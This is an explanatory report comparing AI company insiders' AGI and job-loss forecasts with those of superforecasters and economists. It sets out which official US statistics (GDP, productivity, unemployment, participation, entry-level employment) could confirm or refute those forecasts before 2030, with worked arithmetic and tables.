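# Productivity and entry-level employment statistics as tests of AI company forecasts of AGI

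## What are insider AGI timelines, and which official statistics could test them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. "Insider timelines" are the dates by which leaders and staff of the companies building the most advanced AI, along with some close associates, expect AGI. Most of them expect it within a few years. Most generalist forecasters, people with proven accuracy across many subjects, give dates decades later. AI that could do most office work should eventually change how much an economy produces and whom it employs, both of which governments measure. Whether the change should show before 2030 depends on each group's forecasts, which differ in more than their dates.

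### The insiders' dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very fast progress, begins by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by April 2025. Anthropic gave an earlier date, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, introduced that term in an essay to mean a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test, and judged it unlikely to come true.

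OpenAI has a target date for something narrower than AGI, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI posted on September 6, reports "strong progress" toward that target. It also says that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company has reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The post gives no comparable definition of the full researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. The intern is a long way from that, since people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

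The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed dates. One of its milestones is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A median date is one that the forecaster thinks as likely to prove too late as too early.)

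Their dates moved only slightly earlier in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a new method. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028. The starting value is disputed, because METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, though it thought selection of participants had biased the result downward. Starting from 1.2 and keeping the other two numbers gives about May 2029, so even a large disagreement over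 today's uplift shifts the date by about a year if growth is exponential. Brendan Halstead thought the group's full model too confident and gave his own figures of a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

Then in November the group's forecasts jumped. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on internal data and staff interviews. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model run had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November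 below 4%. All the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, roughly defined as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind this jump. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own statements point the same way as the jump. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatically accelerated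 progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) approved of the direction of the update but still put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

Ramez Naam disagrees more deeply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October. He used little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released records of similar quality. METR's finding and Naam's come from different companies and measure different things, so both could be accurate.

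### The forecasters' dates

The latest large survey on the other side is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, and superforecasters, whose past predictions were among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor, and outperformed the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

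The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047. These years assume that the panel will agree before 2100, so they are slightly earlier than the panel's overall forecast. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of recognized AGI by 2039 and an unconditional median in the later 2050s.

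| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | Company will slow or stop if it cannot make the work safe |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Assumption about slowdowns unclear at the time |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
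| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, by majority view of the panel | 2050 | Happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, by majority view of the panel | 2047 | Happens before 2100 (80% likely) |

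OpenAI's March 2028 target concerns a single occupation, and the company could meet it while AI still did an accountant's job badly, so the gap between that date and 2050 doesn't measure the disagreement. The November forecast of AI that can automate all white-collar work is a fairer comparison. The AI Futures Project requires a system as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is, if anything, a higher standard of ability than the survey's, though it omits the survey's requirements on price and commercial release. On this comparison, the two groups hold incompatible views about what AI will be able to do.

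Their near-term forecasts are closer. The survey also asked when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Superforecasters thus expect fast progress in software but still put AGI about two decades later. Timing may also explain some of the gap, since the survey closed on May 11, six months before METR's assessment.

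### What the official statistics measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services produced in a country, and GDP growth is its rate of change after adjusting for inflation. In the US, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, compiles the GDP figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, compiles the productivity and employment figures.

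Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The main US series covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and private households. A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work produces ten an hour. If it makes 1,050 loaves in the same 100 hours next year, its productivity rises 5%, and it adds to GDP without cutting anyone's hours. Its productivity also rises about 5% if it makes the same 1,000 loaves in 95 hours, but then it adds nothing to GDP and needs less labor. Anyone looking for the effects of AI therefore has to read productivity alongside output and employment.

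Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured labor and capital does not explain. Economists weight each input by its share of income. Suppose the bakery that made 50 extra loaves had also increased its oven capacity by 9%, and capital earns a third of its income. The ovens then account for 3 percentage points of the 5% rise, and TFP grew by 2%. During an investment boom, more equipment per worker can lift labor productivity without any gain in TFP. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites average TFP growth of around 2% a year in the postwar United States, and a jump of 0.6 percentage points associated with the information-technology boom of the late 1990s.

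The labor force is everyone who is working or actively looking for work, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. The labor force participation rate is the labor force as a share of the civilian population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons. It was 62.6% in 2025. A graduate who loses a job and searches for another raises the unemployment rate. If she gives up and goes back to university, she is no longer counted as unemployed and lowers the participation rate instead, so either rate alone can miss displaced workers. Both rates come from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households each month.

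No official series measures entry-level employment. The usual substitute is the number of young workers, often those aged 22 to 25, in particular occupations. The household survey records age and occupation, but it reaches so few 23-year-old programmers in any month that the count varies by chance. BLS's much larger annual survey of employers covers occupations in detail but does not record age. Because of these limits, researchers often use private payroll records.

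| Statistic | Publisher | Frequency | Usual delay of the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | BEA | Quarterly | About four weeks after the quarter, with two further estimates at monthly intervals |
| Labor productivity | BLS | Quarterly | Five to six weeks after the quarter, with a revision about a month later |
| TFP | BLS | Annual | A few months after the year ends |
| Unemployment rate | BLS | Monthly | About a week after the month ends |
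| Labor force participation | BLS | Monthly | About a week after the month ends |
| Entry-level employment | No official series; estimates from BLS survey data or private payrolls | Monthly at best | About a week for the survey, variable for payrolls |

Government shutdowns can disrupt this calendar. Because of the one in autumn 2025, there was no household survey for that October. BEA also revises several years of GDP each September, which changes the productivity figures. If OpenAI met its target in March 2028, the first GDP estimate covering that month would come out at the end of April, but TFP for 2028 would not appear until 2029. Between now and the end of 2029, BLS should publish only three new annual TFP figures, for 2026, 2027 and 2028.

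### When a missing signal counts

A missing signal counts against a forecast only to the extent that the forecast made the signal likely. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under another.

Suppose a friend says she posted a parcel on Monday, but you suspect she posted it on Wednesday. 90% of parcels posted on Monday arrive by Thursday, compared with 30% of those posted on Wednesday. Thursday passes and the parcel hasn't arrived. The chance of this was 10% if she posted it on Monday and 70% if she posted it on Wednesday, so the likelihood ratio of Monday to Wednesday is one to seven.

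Someone who began with even odds should now give Monday one chance in eight. If the post is slow, and only 15% of Monday's parcels and 5% of Wednesday's arrive by Thursday, the ratio becomes 85 to 95. The same empty doormat then lowers the chance of Monday only from 50% to 47%.

How soon official statistics could reflect AGI depends on how quickly businesses adopt a new capability and how quickly that adoption affects measured output. This could be slow, partly because of the productivity J-curve, in which early spending on reorganization and skills goes uncounted. The statistics also test some forecasts better than others. An automated coder would first be used inside one company, and replacing a few thousand engineers would barely change the figures for a labor force of about 170 million. The monthly figures are a much better test of Amodei's forecast of heavy losses among junior office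 jobs.

The second probability in the ratio must be estimated just as carefully, because a statistic can distinguish the two views only where they predict different values. Superforecasters who expect AI to manage day-long software tasks by 2028 may also expect some gain in productivity, so a modest rise would be likely under both views and would be weak evidence for either.

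## What have AI company leaders predicted for jobs and growth before 2030?

In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in an interview for the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. This is the best-known economic forecast from inside an AI company. It is easier to test than almost anything else the heads of AI companies have said about the economy, because it has a deadline and the government publishes the unemployment rate every month.

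The wording is still open to interpretation. The sentence with the numbers is Axios's paraphrase, and "could" leaves unclear how likely Amodei thought the outcome was. His closest direct quotation describes a world where cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios presented as one very possible scenario. He presumably meant a 20% unemployment rate, since about 40% of American adults already have no job, many because they are retired, studying or looking after family.

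### The forecast in numbers of people

The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, and roughly 7 million people were unemployed in a labor force of about 170 million. In a labor force that size, Amodei's range of 10% to 20% would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed people, an increase of 10 to 27 million. A 10% rate would match the peak after the 2008 financial crisis. A 20% rate would exceed the brief spike to nearly 15% in April 2020, and the US has not had unemployment that high since the 1930s.

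Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would not by itself raise unemployment to 20%, the top of the forecast range. If everyone who lost such a job kept looking for work and found none, unemployment would reach 10% after about 10 million lost jobs, which means there must have been 20 million entry-level white-collar jobs to begin with. Reaching 20% would take 27 million lost jobs out of 54 million, which is about a third of everyone now employed and far too many to be entry-level office workers. Unemployment that high would require losses well beyond junior staff, or a fall in spending that puts other people out of work too.

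Half of these jobs could also disappear without much change in unemployment, because some of the people who would have filled them might become electricians or nurses, and others might stay at university. The claim about jobs therefore needs a separate test. There is no official series for entry-level employment, so anyone judging the claim in 2030 will have to choose which occupations and ages count as entry-level, and whether to compare employment with its May 2025 level or with an estimate of what it would have been without AI.

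### Amodei's later statements

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, Amodei told the Wall Street Journal that GDP growth of 5–10% could coincide with 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. He called this combination "the signature of this technology" and acknowledged that it had almost never happened before. The unemployment figure was the bottom of his earlier range, and PYMNTS does not say when he thought this could happen.

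A few days later Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs, with the same window of one to five years, but used softer verbs. Axios had written "wipe out", whereas he wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs and, further on, that it would leave them "disrupted". A job can be disrupted even if the same person still holds it, so this version is harder to prove wrong. His section on the labor market gives no unemployment rate. He also complained that some readers had taken him to mean that AI was already displacing workers, and agreed that it probably wasn't. By his own account, then, stable employment figures up to January 2026 are not evidence against his forecast.

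Most of the essay's economic argument is about why AI should differ from earlier machines. Farm machinery first made farmers more productive and only later replaced most of them, and their descendants found work in factories and then offices. Amodei expects this adjustment to go badly with AI, partly because the technology is improving faster than people can retrain. AI also affects an unusually broad range of work. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so someone displaced from one field could normally move to another, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Earlier machines left some tasks for people to do, but AI companies look for weaknesses in each model and train the next one to overcome them.

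He also answers the objection that businesses will be slow to adopt AI. He accepts that some will take years, and says this is why his jobs forecast extends to five years even though he expects powerful AI much sooner. He doubts the delay will be long, because start-ups can either help slower companies adopt the technology or take their customers.

He wrote that sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible", an idea he credited to one of his earlier essays. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% growth and in under four at 20%. He gave no starting date, so 2% growth in 2029 would not contradict him.

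Amodei gave more specific dates in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put a 90% chance on a "country of geniuses in a data center", another of his names for powerful AI, arriving within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he described as more like 50/50, that it would take only one to three years. He was less sure how soon afterward AI companies would earn trillions of dollars in revenue. He thought it might take one or two years and allowed for as many as five, though he was skeptical it would take that long. Even so, he found it hard to imagine that the industry would not be earning trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, powerful AI arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. Company accounts could show whether he was right about revenue much sooner than GDP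 data could show whether he was right about growth.

In the same interview he complained that people confuse predictions about AI's abilities with predictions about jobs. When he forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, some listeners thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and some other places, but that many stages lie between AI writing 90% of code and companies needing 90% fewer engineers. In his account, AI first writes all the code, then does most of the engineers' other tasks, then all of their present ones, while the engineers move on to managing the work. He expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90% eventually, but he gave no date.

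By May 2026 Amodei was emphasizing a more hopeful possibility. He told a financial industry event that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). The argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

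Whether this saves jobs depends on demand. Suppose a law firm's staff spend ten hours on each contract, and AI takes over nine of them. If lower prices lead clients to order ten times as many contracts, the firm needs as many staff as before. If they order three times as many, it needs 70% fewer. Amodei's figure of 90% doesn't indicate how much demand will grow.

The same arithmetic appears in the January essay as a stage that farming passed through before machines took over nearly all the work, so the idea was not a reversal. Amodei also said in May that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might therefore cause "big disruption". Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei might have changed his emphasis because of new evidence, or because his earlier language had become too damaging for a company with political and legal troubles.

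Amodei strengthened his warnings again in June, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. He added in a footnote that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox. "Enduring" job loss is a stronger claim than the spike in unemployment he warned of in 2025, which could be temporary. But he gave no number or date, so the new warning is almost impossible to test.

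The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay proposes government responses to three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. These levels are thresholds for action, so the 10% tier is not a second prediction of 10% unemployment. Anthropic stated that it could not confidently forecast AI's abilities even a few years ahead. The framework shows that Anthropic regards the unemployment rate as the main measure of whether AI is disrupting work, although the company also wants governments to watch labor force participation, wages and labor's share of national income.

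### Disagreement inside Anthropic

In a July 2026 essay, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a much milder forecast. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, "at least not because of AI". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, summarized his reasons. Unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had not worsened relative to other workers. Claude's abilities were also uneven, with no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which it handled every task, and people with more expertise got better results from it. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations, in line with a Stanford study of payroll records.

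His forecast is easier to test than most because it has a deadline of July 2027, but he did not define "noticeably". He also specified "because of AI", so a rise in unemployment would refute him only if economists could trace it to AI. If the unemployment rate were still near 4% next July, nobody would need to settle the causes to show that he was right.

McCrory and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei's forecast period ends almost three years after McCrory's. Suppose the unemployment rate is still 4.2% in July 2027. To reach 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, by May 2030, it would have to rise 5.8 percentage points in 34 months. That is slower than during the last financial crisis, when it rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years. Reaching 20%, the top of his range, would be very hard, because the rate would have to rise almost half a point a month for the whole period.

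McCrory acknowledged that the outlook could change if AI began to automate innovation, including the development of better AI. Standard economic models allow extremely fast growth in that case, but he did not expect it on the schedule or scale that Amodei had described.

### Other leaders and *AI 2027*

Axios reported that leaders of other AI companies had privately shared Amodei's concern, but few have publicly given numbers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a September 2024 essay that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He expects AI to bring another such change, but no statistic could show by 2030 whether he was right. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he expected AI to start affecting junior jobs and internships that year, but he did not say by how much.

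Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, made a bolder prediction in December 2025, when he wrote on X that double-digit economic growth would come within 12 to 18 months, or by June 2027. This is the earliest deadline for any of the growth predictions here, but he did not say how long the growth had to last. The US government reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, and in the third quarter of 2020 that rate was about 35%, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. One such quarter would not be a sign of transformative AI, so a fair test would use growth over at least a full year.

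The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Imas is one of the two economists whose arguments Amodei had cited in May for his more hopeful account of jobs, so one can accept that account without expecting explosive growth. Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the International Monetary Fund are closer to the economists' view. They expect higher productivity and only a small increase in unemployment, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

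Other well-known predictions mention jobs but are about what AI will be able to do. In January 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. He thought this would eventually reduce the need for people to write code, but didn't say when. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. Employment figures can test this claim only if he meant that employers would actually have handed those tasks over to AI by August 2027, rather than just that AI would be able to do them. In that case, the effect on office work should be very large and easy to see.

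The *AI 2027* scenario includes surprisingly few economic statistics, given how quickly its AI systems improve. By late 2026 in the scenario, AI has taken some jobs and created others, the stock market has risen 30% in a year, and the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. In the spring of 2027, an AI system outperforms the best human programmers, but at first it mostly works on improving AI inside one company. By mid-2027, after a cheap AI remote worker goes on sale, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers. Enormous GDP growth and widespread job losses come in 2028, in one of the scenario's two endings. The scenario does not give an unemployment rate, so its most testable economic predictions for the period before 2028 are about jobs for programmers and other junior office staff.

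| Kind of prediction | Who and when | Claim | Deadline | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a statistic | Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2030 | Monthly unemployment rate |
| Names a statistic | Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2030 | Survey or payroll estimates, after agreement on definitions |
| Names a statistic | Musk, December 2025 | Double-digit growth | June 2027 | GDP growth, preferably over a full year |
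| Names a statistic | Amodei, January 2026 | Growth of 5–10% possible alongside 10% unemployment | None | GDP growth and unemployment together |
| Names a statistic | Amodei, January 2026 | Sustained growth of 10–20% may be possible | None | GDP growth over several years |
| Names a statistic | Amodei, February 2026 | Trillions of dollars in AI revenue | Before 2030 | Company accounts |
| Names a statistic | McCrory, July 2026 | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | Unemployment rate, plus evidence on causes if it rises |
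| Vague | Altman, September 2024 | Prosperity that is hard to imagine today | None | Nothing before 2030 |
| Vague | Hassabis, January 2026 | AI starts to affect junior jobs | End of 2026 | Any slowdown in hiring with a link to AI |
| Vague | Amodei, June 2026 | Decent possibility of significant, enduring job loss | None | Nothing before 2030 |
| Capability only | Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Tests of AI on engineering work |
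| Capability only, on the likelier reading | Suleyman, February 2026 | AI automates most office tasks | August 2027 | Tests of AI on office work |

### Early AGI without mass unemployment

Amodei expects both early AGI and heavy job losses, but his own dates show that the first could happen without the second by 2030. If powerful AI arrives in early 2028 and large revenues take the full five years he was willing to consider, the economic effects would come in 2033, and unemployment could still be normal in May 2030. He thinks such a long delay is unlikely, but someone could agree with everything he says about the technology and disagree with him about how businesses will behave.

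In September 2026 the Anthropic economist McCrory and several colleagues published a model of the US economy in 2030, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains for a general audience. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, but businesses still do most knowledge work without it. The economy grows at twice its normal rate, and unemployment stays within its historical range. Unemployment rises above the levels of a typical recession only in the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks, that businesses adopt it quickly, and that almost no new knowledge work appears for people. The scenarios are conditional and have no probabilities assigned to them, and some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme one was better read as a thought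 experiment.

Mass unemployment could also come without AGI. Amodei defines powerful AI as able to do most or all jobs, so a much weaker system might be able to replace junior staff. A financial crisis could push unemployment to 10% without AI, as one did in 2009. High unemployment in 2029 would therefore support Amodei's forecast only if there were evidence that AI had caused it.

The probabilities of early AGI and of 10% unemployment can therefore be far apart. For example, a forecaster might give AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it does, she puts the chance of unemployment reaching 10% by May 2030 at one in three, because adoption may be slow or demand for human work may grow. If it doesn't, she puts the chance at 3%. Her overall probability of 10% unemployment is then about 18%, so she expects Amodei's jobs forecast to fail even though her AGI date is among the earliest.

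## How much would rapid AI progress raise growth by 2030?

Amodei has said that AI may make growth of 10–20% a year possible. Economists expect growth of only a little over 3% a year up to 2030, even if AI outperforms people at most tasks by then. If they are right, AGI could arrive early and GDP could still look fairly normal at the end of the decade.

Their forecasts come from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, separate from the institute's survey of AGI dates. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, led the survey with Otto Kuusela of the institute. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they collected forecasts of the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

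### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can write literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and cuts years of research to months or even days. Robots can help in any home or factory. This is close to AGI, but more demanding in that it also requires robots.

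The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the institute told participants that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use. A capability counted only if AI matched people on cost and reliability. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy without assuming any scenario, and again assuming each one in turn came true.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public 18%.

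### The growth and employment forecasts

The table shows each group's median forecasts. "Expected" means the forecast without any assumption about AI, and "rapid" means the forecast for the rapid scenario. The growth figures are annual averages for 2025–2029, and the participation rates are for the start of 2030.

| Group | GDP growth, expected | GDP growth, rapid | TFP growth, expected | TFP growth, rapid | Participation, expected | Participation, rapid |
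|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 62.0% | 60.6% |

All four groups expect GDP growth to stay close to its 2021 to 2025 average of 2.4% a year. Rapid AI progress raises the economists' median forecast by 0.8 percentage points and the AI experts' by 1.2 points. That would be strong growth but within historical experience, since the US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. In the rapid scenario, TFP growth is about double its recent rate of 1%.

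The averages don't fully show how much growth would accelerate. The growth forecasts end in 2029, but the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so AI would be less advanced for much of the forecast period. If growth were an ordinary 2.5% in 2025, 2026 and 2027, it would have to reach 4.5% in both 2028 and 2029 to produce the economists' average of 3.3%. The AI experts' average of 3.7% would require 5.5% in both years. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 could therefore agree with these forecasters about how AI affects the economy and still predict faster growth by 2029 than they do.

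Economists were also very unsure. Their median forecasts for the rapid scenario were a 10% chance of growth below 1.2% and a 10% chance of growth above 5.5%. In their ordinary forecast, those limits were 1.0% and 4.0%. Growth of 3% would fall well within both ranges. The AI experts allowed for more extreme results, with a 10% chance of growth above 6.5% in the rapid scenario.

The employment forecasts are far milder than Amodei's. Economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 is 6% in the rapid scenario, compared with 5% in their ordinary forecast. For workers aged 20 to 24, the figures are 11% and 9.5%. With or without rapid progress, they expect business and analytical jobs, the survey's white-collar category, to make up about 21% of the labor force, up from 20.4% in 2025. That share could hold steady even if companies replaced junior staff with senior staff, but youth unemployment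 of 11% is hard to reconcile with losing half of all entry-level office jobs.

Labor force participation changes more. Economists expect it to fall from 62.6% to 61% in any case, partly because the population is aging. They expect rapid AI progress to lower it almost two points further, to 59.1% in the institute's chart or 59.3% in its text. The rate covers about 270 million people, so this further drop would mean roughly 5 million fewer people working or looking for work.

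Economists' growth forecasts are mild largely because they expect slow adoption. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3% in 2024. In written explanations, many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, the time needed to build data centers, trade wars and declining immigration.

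The survey is a weak guide to opinion inside AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed it. The institute kept 121 after checking that they met its criteria. Only 27 of these worked in the AI industry, and the main results combine their answers with those of 25 policy researchers. The institute picked engineers and researchers at random from companies that included both frontier developers and well-funded start-ups, so they may not share the timelines of insiders like Amodei. People willing to spend about eight hours on a survey may also be unusual. The institute weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those it had invited, but did not do this for the AI experts. It also showed participants charts of past data, which may have pulled their forecasts toward historical rates.

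### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

The Forecasting Research Institute broke down the variance in surveyed economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by source. Individual economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84%, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16%, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was for just 0.3%. These results point against an earlier explanation. Tom Cunningham, whose *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) tabulates published predictions, had argued that forecasters disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

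Most economists see only a modest difference in growth between the scenarios, with rapid progress adding about one percentage point compared with the others. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, but raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth. The economists disagreed more about how fast the economy would grow if the rapid scenario happened. A quarter forecast growth of 2.9% or less, and another quarter forecast 4.5% or more.

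Some of this disagreement may be about how capable the AI would be, because the rapid scenario sets a minimum level of ability and no maximum. One economist might imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines something far more powerful. The institute acknowledges this problem but thinks it is small, because participants' written explanations described broadly similar kinds of AI. In February 2026, the institute questioned a separate expert panel, which gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts. This supports the institute's conclusion for experts of this kind. The result may not apply to people who expect both AGI in 2027 and double-digit growth, because the survey probably included few of them.

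### Adding up the tasks that AI can do

Economists who model AI's effect on growth also reach very different answers, sometimes with the same formula. Projections of AI's effect on labor productivity growth over the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year, according to Haskel and Corrado, who draw on a review that Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) wrote for the OECD, *Miracle or Myth?*

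The lowest of these comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises TFP by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. If cleaning makes up 2% of GDP and a new machine halves its cost, TFP rises by 1%.

For AI, the calculation has four inputs. AI could help with tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP, and using it would be profitable for 23% of those tasks. It would cut labor costs on them by 27%, and labor accounts for 57% of their total cost. Multiplying 0.199 by 0.23, 0.27 and 0.57 gives 0.007, so TFP would rise by 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. That change would be too small to detect in the official figures.

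Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks for which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
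| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 |

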